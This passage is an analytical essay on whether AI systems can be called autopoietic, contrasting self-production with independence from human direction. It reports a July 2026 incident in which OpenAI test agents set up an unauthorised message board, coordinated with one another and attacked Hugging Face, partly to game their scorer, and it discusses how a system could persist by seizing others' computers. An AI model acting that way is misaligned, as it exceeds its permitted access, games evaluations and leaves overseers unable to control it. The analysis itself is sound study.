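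A tester would also have to decide what counts as a patch. Rewriting a broken program obviously does, but restarting a frozen server is less clear. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, which don't show how long real agents would last. Passing Chojecki's test for "maintenance closure" also doesn't imply operational closure in Varela's sense, since a program sturdy enough never to need repair would pass without producing anything.

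Testers could treat the other inputs the same way. The first phase of OpenLife in effect did this for money, since the researchers gave the agents a fixed sum and waited to see whether they would replace it. Testers could also close an agent's accounts, or keep technicians away from its servers, and record how long its performance stayed above 80 per cent. If it lasted two days without its accounts and eight months without its technicians, those figures would be more useful to a buyer than the word "self-maintaining".

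To pass Chojecki's related test for "expansion closure", a system has to find and install a new tool and do better because of it, and the improvement has to disappear when the testers take the tool away. The same removal check would work for self-repair. If a company credits its agent's repair program with a year of smooth running, testers can switch the program off and see whether anything changes.

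### Systems that resemble an economy

OpenLife's agents stored what they learned as text and did not retrain their language models. An agent that lasted long enough would need a better model, which somebody else would have to train. Some people who call AI systems autopoietic are thinking of a system that could make its own successors, which would no longer depend on people for training.

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "autopoietic" for a system that maintains itself and expands, perhaps indefinitely, by using resources to gain access to more resources. She compares it to an independent, self-sustaining economy. In her account, such a system can exist without any other autopoietic system.

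She counts, for example, a group of people on an island as autopoietic if they can survive there for a long time and develop technology. She also counts an economy of robots that repair themselves, build more robots, gather resources and invent things. She doesn't count a car or a moon base that necessarily depends on Earth for resources. The internet extends what people can do, but it can't produce or maintain itself either.

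The word "necessarily" matters in the moon base case. Suppose two bases both import their oxygen, but one could extract it from lunar rock and buys it from Earth only because that is cheaper. If the supply ships stopped, only that base would survive. A list of current suppliers would not distinguish the two bases, so one also has to ask what would happen if the suppliers stopped.

Unlike the biological meaning, Taylor's requires growth. Maturana and Varela counted a cell as autopoietic even if it never divided. Taylor also doesn't require, as they did, that a system make its own boundary, so the islanders would qualify even if they had never built a wall or a boat.

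Taylor worries about systems that begin as a computer program and then do all their own thinking. Such a system would have to work out for itself what is good, and she argues that making it safe would require answering very hard philosophical questions. She regards other kinds of automation as closer to ordinary technology, though still potentially very dangerous.

Taylor allows a fully automated system to use people as "actuators", who do physical work for it, as long as robots could in principle replace them. A system could therefore be autopoietic in her sense even if thousands of technicians replaced its processors. This suits her purpose, because she is asking whose thinking would shape the future. But someone who hears the phrase "self-sustaining economy" may wrongly assume that people would have nothing left to do.

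### A million hours

Taylor also describes an "almost fully automated" system, which gets a limited amount of help from people, say less than 1,000,000 hours in total. After that, it no longer needs people to do any of its thinking.

A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so 500 employees would use up the million hours in one year, 50 in ten years, and 20 in 25 years. Because the limit is on total hours, even a small permanent staff eventually exceeds it. If the system still needed its 20 employees in the twenty-sixth year, it would not have met the definition.

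One also has to decide which hours count. A language model learns from text that people wrote, often for other reasons. If a model trained on a trillion words, and the writers produced 1,000 words an hour, the text would represent a billion hours of work, a thousand times Taylor's limit. The limit is therefore useful only if the count leaves out such text or starts at a stated date after the first training.

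Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that "autopoietic" was a useful category that captured half of what was interesting about AI that repeatedly improves itself. He thought a slightly different economic idea also mattered, namely automation that can keep growing with a fixed amount of human input and without strongly diminishing returns. He wasn't sure whether the two ideas were equivalent. Taylor answered that they seemed different, because Christiano's kind of automation needs people to keep thinking for it, even if not much.

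Suppose 100 people direct a network of automated factories and laboratories whose output doubles every year. In the tenth year, the network produces 512 times as much as in the first, with the same 100 people, so the human work per unit of output has fallen by 99.8 per cent. But those people have worked 2,000,000 hours over the ten years, and if the network would eventually stop without them, it is not autopoietic by Taylor's definition.

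A system like this could transform an economy without being self-sustaining, so its continued need for people is no reason to worry less about the speed of change. A system could also need very little human work for each unit of output and still be unable to run without people, if the last 100 workers do the one job that nothing else can do.

### What the laboratories' figures count

AI companies usually call the making of successors recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. But according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), leading companies define the term differently. Some use it whenever AI helps improve a model, and others only when AI does the work fully autonomously.

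The broader definition was met years ago. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company, xAI, "every successive model is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated. He might have meant that the earlier model writes the code while people still supply nearly everything else.

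Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the narrower definition and concedes that the company has not yet met it. It reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not people. But the figure is a share of lines, so it doesn't show what share of the necessary human work has disappeared.

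For each change that a system makes to itself, part of Chojecki's scale is an estimate of how much of the proposing, implementing and checking happened without people. By default, it is the average of the three shares. Suppose an engineer thinks of a change, a model writes 80 of the 100 lines of code, and software carries out half the checks. The change scores 0 for proposing, 0.8 for implementing and 0.5 for checking. The average is about 0.43, much lower than the model's 0.8 share of the code.

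In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three kinds of measurement: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The best-known result is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. CityNews explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

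The 26 per cent and the 80 per cent are compatible, since a model can write most of the code for a project that a person leads. The lower figure is more relevant to making successors, because leading a task includes deciding how to do it. But a person still writes the prompt and supervises the work, so even if the lower figure reached 100 per cent, it would not show that Claude could develop its successor alone.

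Anthropic also describes an experiment in which Claude came closer to working alone. The problem was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent of it, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing.

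The agents designed every experiment, which is strong evidence that they can take over much of a well-defined research project. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The evidence about choosing a direction is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour and their choices left room for improvement, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestions to the researchers' choices 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

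The jobs that people keep can also limit how fast the whole system works. Suppose a piece of research used to take people 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code and 20 spent choosing experiments and reviewing results. If AI cut the 80 hours to nothing, the research would still take 20 hours, so it could go at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already met a version of it, because its staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

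OpenAI has a similar aim. In September it announced an automated "research intern", which can do, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. If it succeeds, people might do much less of the research, but the research would still need chips, electricity and money.

### How far outsiders can check

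Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Employees' impressions are a particular problem. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

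METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) goes much further. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR does not accept payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access to their models.

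The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Yet METR also found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their using AI as a research assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

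These findings fit Christiano's idea better than Taylor's. They suggest that people can develop models much faster with AI's help, but not that development would continue without people. To test Christiano's idea properly, we would also need to know how many hours the staff worked before and after the acceleration. If Anthropic had doubled its research staff in the meantime, the human input would not have been fixed.

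Outsiders can't check all the reasoning behind the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish argues that publishing it would have revealed commercial secrets and helped other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

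### The part that research cannot supply

Even if AI took over all the research, it would still need machines to run on. The computer scientist Peter Bentley makes this objection in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* He calls it "nonsense" to think that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. In his view, a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

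This is too strict as a condition for any improvement at all, because a better training method can produce a better model on the same chips. The same article describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that tried out ways to train a language model with 30 billion parameters and used the results to plan its next experiments. The model's scores rose modestly over four rounds.

People disagree about how far it could go. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues from METR's report that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. But thezvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Anthropic says that the supply of energy and computing power might limit progress, and it names the pace of chip manufacturing and power grid expansion as possible constraints.

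Bentley's objection is much stronger against the claim that such a system would sustain itself. Suppose AI systems ran a laboratory's research without help, and the world's chip factories then closed. The laboratory could keep training new models, and might get more out of its processors, but only until those processors failed.

Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, doubts there will ever be an obvious "last" model built by humans, because she expects people to hand over responsibility gradually. They might hand over coding one year and the choice of experiments several years later, while still building the data centres and paying for the electricity.

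## Telling self-production apart from independence of human direction

Making one's own parts is different from escaping human control, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because writers use "autonomous" for both. An animal that makes all its own cells may spend its life under human control on a farm. An AI system may act against people's wishes even though it depends on them for chips and electricity.

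### What researchers have meant by "autonomous"

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed how researchers used the word in artificial life, a field that builds and simulates lifelike systems. They found no agreed definition. Most uses related to self-governance, the meaning of the word's Greek roots, but researchers disagreed about what a system had to govern.

Many researchers have used "autonomous" to describe how a system behaves. In its loosest sense, the word could cover even a remote-controlled Mars rover. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used it for robots without a cable, which carry their own power and computing. Rolf Pfeifer used it more strictly, for robots that work without human intervention, supervision or instruction. Others required the system to pursue goals, which a designer might have chosen, or to cope reliably with changing surroundings. Froese and colleagues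 call all of this behavioural autonomy. A system can have it no matter who built the system or decided what counts as part of it.

Almost anything can meet the criterion of behavioural autonomy. One definition of an agent that acts on its own agenda also covered thermostats, as its author acknowledged. Two other researchers objected that a robot might count as autonomous even though the experimenter had dictated nearly everything it did.

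The other group of uses comes from Maturana and Varela and concerns constitutive autonomy. These uses are more precise, but hardly anything except organisms has this kind of autonomy, even under the wider definition that Varela gave in 1979. A bacterium would fall apart if its metabolism stopped for good, but a robot vacuum cleaner remains the same object even if it never leaves its box, because its existence doesn't depend on what it does.

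Froese and colleagues suggest treating the two as separate dimensions. Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees, and parts of it are measurable, such as how quickly a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance. A walking robot that regains its balance half a second after a push is more stable than one that takes three seconds.

Theorists disagree about whether constitutive autonomy also comes in degrees. Varela thought it does not, but the philosopher Mark Bickhard held that a system is more autonomous the more it actively contributes to its own persistence. By his measure, even software that only restarts itself after a crash has a little autonomy.

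In 2007, Froese and colleagues judged that artificial agents had gained behavioural autonomy since the early 1990s, while in most research designers still defined what an agent was and what counted as its survival. Today's language-model agents continue this trend. They work for longer without help, but they do not make more of their own parts.

We can't tell from either dimension whether a system is independent of human direction. A system is independent in this sense only if people don't set its goals and can't effectively correct or stop it. Pfeifer's condition requires only that people leave a robot alone, not that they be unable to control it. A robot lawnmower may work unsupervised all afternoon, but its owner can still switch it off at any time. Independence also differs from constitutive autonomy because it is a relation between a system and the people around it, so it can change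 while the system stays the same.

### Cases that have one without another

Some systems have only one or two kinds of autonomy, so one kind doesn't always bring the others. The table gives five cases, with the two parts of independence in separate columns.

| Case | Behavioural autonomy | Constitutive autonomy | Do people set its goals? | Can people correct or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy cow | Yes | Yes | Partly, through breeding and training | Yes |
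| Bacteria in a sealed flask | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Influenza virus | Hardly any | No | No | Only in part |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Yes | No | People set the tasks but not the attack | Yes, but only once they had noticed |

A cow finds grass and avoids other cows' horns without instructions, and she makes her own blood, bone and milk. But the farmer decides where she lives, when she breeds and when she dies. Nobody had to give her the goal of eating, but people can override that goal and any other she has.

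Whether people can control an organism can depend on where it is. Suppose a strain of bacteria resists every available antibiotic. A technician can kill the bacteria in a sealed flask by heating it, but doctors may be unable to stop them once they infect a patient. The bacteria make their own components in the same way in both places, so constitutive autonomy cannot explain the difference in control.

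Unlike the cow, the influenza virus is independent of human direction but not autopoietic, because the cells it infects make its parts. Vaccines have reduced the harm it does without getting rid of it. One could object that a virus has no goals, so it makes little sense to ask who sets them, and that AI agents that pursue tasks are therefore a better test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead, many of them contacted one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

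According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how that program worked.

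METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions. Some also took part in experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

OpenAI set only some of the agents' goals. It chose the tasks, and most of what the agents did was meant to get a passing score. But it did not choose the attack, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some of an agent's goals came from other agents, rather than from a person or from the agent itself. In one case, an agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

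The evidence about control is also mixed. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused, and the repairs happened to erase an earlier message board. Those leading the response did not yet understand what the board was, and by 8 July agents had set up another. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until an alert prompted it to on 19 July. It later quarantined the weights of the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner, but for eleven days the people able to do so did not know what was happening.

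The agents never produced the processors they ran on or the electricity they used. Late in the incident they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but this gave them more control over machines that already existed.

Some of the numbers are approximate. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But OpenAI also reports that its agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to, which is enough to show that a system can escape human direction for a time without producing itself.

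### How long independence could last

The incident does not show that such a system could stay independent. The agents used OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could end their activity by stopping the runs. To continue against its operator's wishes, an agent would need another source of computing power.

An AI system might earn the money to rent computers, as the OpenLife agents tried to do, or it might use other people's computers without permission. Either way, it would be maintaining itself without producing itself. Making its own computers would free it from suppliers altogether, but it would not need to go that far if other people's computers remained available.

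Viruses rely on the cells they infect to make their parts, but they can persist if people cannot cut off their supply of hosts. Influenza persists because there are always more people and animals for it to infect. Smallpox depended on human cells just as completely, but vaccination left it with too few people to infect, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

A system's dependence on people therefore gives them control over it only if they can withhold what it needs and are willing to do so. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule every operation and order every drug. The hospital owns the servers and pays for the electricity, but switching the system off might harm patients. If the system began to ignore corrections, the managers might leave it running for months while they prepared a replacement. It could stay outside their control throughout without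 doing anything to maintain itself.

If people were determined to stop a system, however, it would probably have to maintain itself to last. It would have to move to new computers when owners found it on theirs, and adapt when updates broke its programs. If everyone refused to supply it and could enforce the refusal, it would need something like Jessica Taylor's self-sustaining economy. How much a system must maintain itself therefore depends on how much help people withdraw, and the July agents had barely begun to lose that help when OpenAI shut down the tests.

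### Why goals might require self-production

A more ambitious argument for linking self-production to independence starts from the premise that only a self-producing system can have goals of its own. If so, any other system must be pursuing somebody else's goals and so, one might think, is always under somebody's direction.

The most careful version starts from a definition of agency that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009. They wanted to say what distinguishes an action from something that merely happens, without requiring language or conscious intentions. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, restate the three conditions:

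- Individuality: the system produces itself, or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: some things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs to continue existing, and it regulates its behaviour accordingly.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its behaviour, in the sense that it changes its own relation to its surroundings.

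A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It produces itself, its metabolism makes sugar good for it and certain other chemicals poisonous, and it changes how it swims according to how much sugar it encounters.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, retells two examples that show why the second and third conditions are needed. A Parkinson's tremor starts inside the body but does nothing to keep the person alive, so it is not an action. When a cat moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the movement benefits the kitten but comes from the mother, so it is not the kitten's action.

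The first condition is less strict than Maturana and Varela's definition, because a system may qualify by sustaining itself. Barandiaran and Almendros think a network of habits can do this. Someone who runs every morning gets fitter, enjoys running more and is more likely to run the next day, so the habit helps sustain itself. A network of habits does not make its own physical parts, so anyone who accepts it as a basis for agency has given up the claim that goals require a system to do so, although the person who has the habits is alive.

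### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and only partly meet the third.

On individuality, they point out that people build and maintain the models. It is even unclear what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

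The model does not meet the normativity requirement because engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and a wrong answer does not put the model's existence at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros also observe that a model can often identify a mistake in its own answer when asked to check, but may otherwise continue without detecting it.

Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models less harshly on interactional asymmetry. A chatbot only responds to prompts, but when software feeds a model's output back to it, the model can write a plan and then follow it. Its behaviour then depends partly on something it has done, and not just on what a user typed. They nevertheless class language models as automata, which can carry out long sequences of operations without human help but do not define their own identity or norms.

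Agents have since become much harder to describe as reactive. Those in the July incident started from a task somebody had given them, but they went on to set up a means of communication, divide the work and pursue projects that lasted for days. They also sometimes examined what they were doing without a person prompting them. In reasoning OpenAI published, one agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, though it also gave the goal as a reason to continue.

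These developments strengthen the case for interactional asymmetry, but not for individuality. The July agents did not sustain their own existence, and the standards they applied came from their training, their tasks or one another, so by the 2009 conditions they were still not agents in the full sense. The incident counts against using those conditions to judge independence, because 700 systems that failed them took part in an attack that nobody had ordered.

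### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no purely algorithmic system can be a true agent, even if it controls a robot. His main reason is that algorithms, unlike living things, do not manufacture themselves.

He begins with the cycle in which an organism's chemical reactions build the enzymes and membranes that keep those reactions going. He calls these structures constraints because they limit what the reactions can do. The laws of physics allow many different cycles like this, so what an organism does next depends partly on the constraints it has already built.

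Jaeger argues that goals come from self-production. An organism's first goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing, and its other goals, such as finding food, serve that one. People supply an algorithm's instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. The algorithm may choose between tasks without direct human intervention, but only within an objective set by people. He concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of some person or organisation.

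Jaeger grants that a program can imitate a self-producing circle. But he says that today's AI systems are not organised this way, and that adding layers or data would not change that. He also doubts that a simulated organism could reproduce everything a real one can do, partly because computers keep software separate from hardware, a separation Seth also stresses.

His remaining argument is that organisms and algorithms face different kinds of problem. Organisms live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems have no exact definition. A deer that hears a rustle has to work out whether the sound matters. An algorithm lives in a small world of well-defined data, which he thinks it can never leave. Evidence about algorithms' performance is relevant to this claim because it is about what they can do, whereas his claim about goals is about where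 the goals come from.

That claim needs some care, because living things can also have goals that people gave them. Breeders have selected chickens for fast growth, which also gave them a large appetite. People are responsible for how hungry these birds get, but the hunger is still the birds' own, and Jaeger would presumably agree, since eating keeps them alive. If so, a goal can come from outside and still be a system's own. In his account, the goal has to help the system that has it continue to exist.

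Read this way, his argument gives a good reason to deny that today's language models have goals of their own in the biological sense. But it does not follow that people direct everything the models do. Suppose a manager tells a salesman to raise sales, and he forges orders. The goal came from the manager, but she did not direct the forgery and may have forbidden it. Likewise, OpenAI gave its agents an objective, and in July they pursued it in a way that OpenAI had tried to prevent.

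Having goals of its own also doesn't make a system independent of human control. A cow has her own goals by any of these accounts, but the farmer can still stop her from reaching them.

### Whether self-production is enough for goals

The argument so far has been that goals require self-production. Inferring that a machine has goals because it produces itself is a further step, and Tomczyk reports an objection to it that Di Paolo raised in 2005. Autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, so by itself it distinguishes only between existing and not existing. It does not make one living condition better than another.

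Imagine a cell that can survive between 10°C and 45°C. If it merely keeps producing itself, 44°C is no worse for it than 37°C, because it produces itself at both. But if it detects the heat and makes protective proteins before serious damage occurs, it is treating 44°C as worse than 37°C. Di Paolo calls this ability to regulate oneself in unfavourable conditions adaptivity, which, unlike autopoiesis, can be greater or lesser.

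The simulated cell of 1974 shows, at least for those who count it as autopoietic, that self-production and independence of human direction do not always occur together. The cell repairs its membrane without responding to the damage, because the catalyst makes links no faster after a break.

In Di Paolo's account, autopoiesis still supplies the identity that adaptive behaviour protects, so his point does not show that a system could have goals without producing itself. But on his account, a company that proved its machine was self-producing would still have to show that the machine could detect when it was in danger and respond.

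Di Paolo and Evan Thompson belong to a school called enactivism, which builds on Maturana and Varela's work but holds that organisms have purposes and live in a world that is meaningful to them. In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) argue that the circular organisation of living things does not support these claims.

Thompson contrasts a living cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Maturana would not accept the contrast, because he held that the structure of every physical system, living or not, determines how it responds to events. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers a change, but the recorder's construction determines what the change is, so in this sense the recorder is as self-determining as a cell.

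What a bacterium senses affects how it swims, which in turn affects what it senses next. Villalobos and Ward argue that this loop isn't directed at the sugar, because no stage in a closed loop is its target. Observers see the bacterium as directed towards its environment because that is where they are.

Enactivists answer that some things in the environment matter to the bacterium because of how it is built. Sugar is food for it, and some other molecules are not. Villalobos and Ward point out that the same is true of a candle flame, which needs oxygen but not argon. Yet nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen or is looking for it.

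Adaptivity may solve this problem. A flame that runs low on oxygen shrinks and does nothing to find more, but a bacterium that runs low on sugar changes how it swims. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity without examining it, and they accept that there may be other grounds for believing in purposes. But adaptivity is not enough on its own, because a robot vacuum cleaner also returns to its charger when its battery is low. To exclude the robot, an enactivist has to add that the bacterium regulates the process that produces it, while the robot preserves a battery charge that mattered to its designer.

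This combination of self-production and adaptivity is the strongest form of the argument from goals. Someone who follows Maturana can still reply that the bacterium either persists or does not, and that "better" and "worse" belong to the observer's description. An experiment seems unlikely to settle this, since both sides expect the bacterium to swim in the same way. A writer who calls an AI system autopoietic and infers that it has purposes is therefore taking a side in an open dispute, and Maturana, the biologist who coined the word, was on the other side.

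### Whether an autonomous system has to be alive

Tomczyk challenges the argument differently, by asking whether a system must be alive to meet the three conditions of 2009, which do not mention life. She considers a person who works so closely with a device that each continually affects the other, such as someone using a computer program to solve a problem. She argues that the two form a single system, which sets its own boundary, acts for the sake of something it values and is the source of what it does. The system as a whole is not alive, because the device is not, so an autonomous agent need not be alive.

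Tomczyk acknowledges that this system meets the conditions only because of the living person, without whom there would be nothing for the system to value. The example shows that an agent can have parts that are not alive, but not that it can do without living parts. She leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment, though she expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone creates one, would function like a living thing without being biologically alive.

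Her argument also depends on letting the observer decide where a system ends. She draws on Fred Cummins, who reconsidered the kitten example. If the cat and her kitten are treated as one system, the kitten's movement comes from inside that system, and the family becomes an agent. But if observers can draw the boundary wherever they like, they can turn almost any external cause into an internal one. The individuality condition was supposed to prevent this by requiring the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. By the same reasoning, a person and a chatbot may together count as an autonomous agent, but this doesn't show whether the chatbot is autonomous on its own.

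Tomczyk argues that groups can also be autonomous agents, again because of their living members. The group in the July incident, by contrast, had no living members. OpenAI had not grouped these agents together. They found one another and adopted their own rules. METR reports that they used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate their work. The rules did not always work, and OpenAI published one agent's complaint that others had ignored its requests to pause.

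A group that forms without a designer and makes rules for its members has gone some way towards individuality and normativity. But the rules served the agents' attempts to pass a test, and there is little sign that anything was good or bad for the group by helping or threatening its existence. The case would be stronger if a group of agents made rules about keeping their computers running and paying for the electricity, and changed those rules when either was in danger, though even then people might be able to switch the computers off.

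## Checking what the word adds to a claim

Calling an AI system autopoietic may be a strong claim about it or a grand name for something ordinary. To find out which, one can replace the word with a plainer phrase and check whether a reader would still expect the same observations. If so, the word adds nothing to the claim. If the original wording would lead the reader to expect something more, one can look for it.

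Five plain phrases cover most claims about AI, and each needs different evidence.

| Plain phrase | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It repairs its software | Someone breaks a program, and the system recovers without help |
| It edits its own memory | The system changes its stored notes, and its later behaviour changes with them |
| It pays its costs | Its income covers its bills over a stated period |
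| It makes its own parts | Someone removes a part, and the system makes a new one from simpler materials |
| It cannot be stopped | People who know what it is doing try to stop it and fail |

Replacing "autopoietic" with its full biological definition only makes a claim longer. The useful replacement is the strongest phrase that the rest of the text supports.

### An agent "configured" to be autopoietic

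Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, propose a framework for people and AI agents working together. They write that an agent in this framework "can be configured to exhibit autopoiesis", by which they mean it maintains its own boundary and continuously rebuilds itself from within.

They describe their agents with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between "places", which stand for conditions, by way of "transitions", which stand for events. One rule governs the movement:

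M₂ = M₁ + Cδ

M₁ and M₂ list how many tokens each place holds before and after a step, δ counts how often each transition happens during the step, and C records how many tokens each transition adds to or removes from each place.

In a much simplified agent, the three places might be "ready to sense", "data available" and "ready to act". The agent starts with one token in the first place, or (1, 0, 0). Sensing changes the list by (−1, +1, 0), which gives (0, 1, 0). Planning then gives (0, 0, 1), and acting returns the token to the start. This cycle leaves the places, the transitions and C unchanged, because somebody drew them in advance and moving tokens doesn't create new places or transitions. If someone deleted "data available", the agent would have nowhere to put what it sensed, and nothing in the loop would replace the missing place.

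The modeller also decides which places and transitions belong to which agent. While the system runs, a higher-level net can merge two agents, split one, or move a memory module from one to another. The boundaries can therefore change, but it is the higher-level net that changes them.

Wu and Or set a demanding condition for splitting an agent. Each half counts as a real agent only if it can still maintain its boundary and produce itself. But they say that whether a working system should merge or split its agents depends on the designer's goals and on how the system manages its resources. A plain version of their claim would be that a designer can decide what belongs to an agent and let a supervising program revise the decision. Calling the agent "autopoietic" adds the claim that it rebuilds its parts, and the framework would need a mechanism for that before the word fitted.

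### Agents that keep themselves going

Masumori and colleagues made their own substitution when they introduced OpenLife. They place their agents in a tradition that includes autopoiesis, but say they take from it only the idea of an agent acting in ways that help it continue to exist. That phrase fits the OpenLife agents, which tried to earn money before their budget ran out. It leaves out an agent making its own parts and boundary, which the OpenLife agents were never supposed to do.

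The test also works in reverse. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its subject as AI systems that can economically sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. If "autopoietic" replaced that definition, readers would no longer know that the systems sustain themselves economically, and some might think they make their own chips.

The plain definition is still ambiguous, though readers are more likely to notice ambiguity in plain words than in "autopoietic". "Without human involvement" could mean that no human operates the agent or that no human supplies what it runs on. An agent that rents a server with its own earnings may meet the first condition, but it fails the second as long as people run the data centre.

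### A claim that the word improves

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, considers whether language models are alive under several definitions of life, and thinks they "come close" under the autopoietic one. They already write code and training data used to train and run language models. Each model also has a boundary, in that it is a file on a computer, but unlike a cell it does not build that boundary.

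Without the word "autopoietic", Hintze's claim would be that language models help to make other language models and exist as files. That is accurate, but it gives a reader no reason to ask who keeps the file separate from everything else on the disk. The word adds that reason, because an autopoietic system must make its own boundary. Hintze's answer to the question counts against calling the models autopoietic.

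The word also reveals a problem with the other half of the claim. The code and training data that a model writes usually go into a later model, so the model that wrote them gains no new parts. "Close" therefore seems generous, but a reader can see this only because Hintze names a standard that the models have to meet.

| Claim | Plain version | What the plain version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can be configured to exhibit autopoiesis (Wu and Or) | A designer decides which parts belong to an agent, and a supervising program can change this | A promise that the agent rebuilds itself, which the framework does not explain |
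| Lifelike autonomy, in a tradition that includes autopoiesis (Masumori and colleagues) | The agent acts in ways that help it continue to exist | Nothing that they claim |
| Agents sustain their own operation economically (*Self-Sovereign Agent*) | The agent pays its costs, and nobody operates it | Possibly a claim that nobody supplies it either |
| Language models come close to autopoiesis (Hintze) | Language models help to make other models and exist as files | The need for a system to make its own parts and boundary |

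### What AI researchers gain and lose

The philosopher Francesco Bianchini asks more broadly whether the concept of autopoiesis can help researchers build artificial minds. In *Autopoiesis of the artificial* (2023), he finds that the main kinds of AI lack its essential features, but he still thinks the concept could guide future work.

He looks first at cognitive architectures, programs that combine separate modules for abilities such as memory, perception and decision-making. He calls them allopoietic because programmers build and mostly maintain them. Neural networks look more promising because training reorganises their connections, but designers have already chosen the arrangement of layers, and a network does not go on constructing itself as a nervous system does.

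The AI systems that perform best on cognitive tasks are not autopoietic, so autopoiesis cannot explain their performance. Bianchini accepts that their success separates cognition from life, although Maturana and Varela had tried to join the two.

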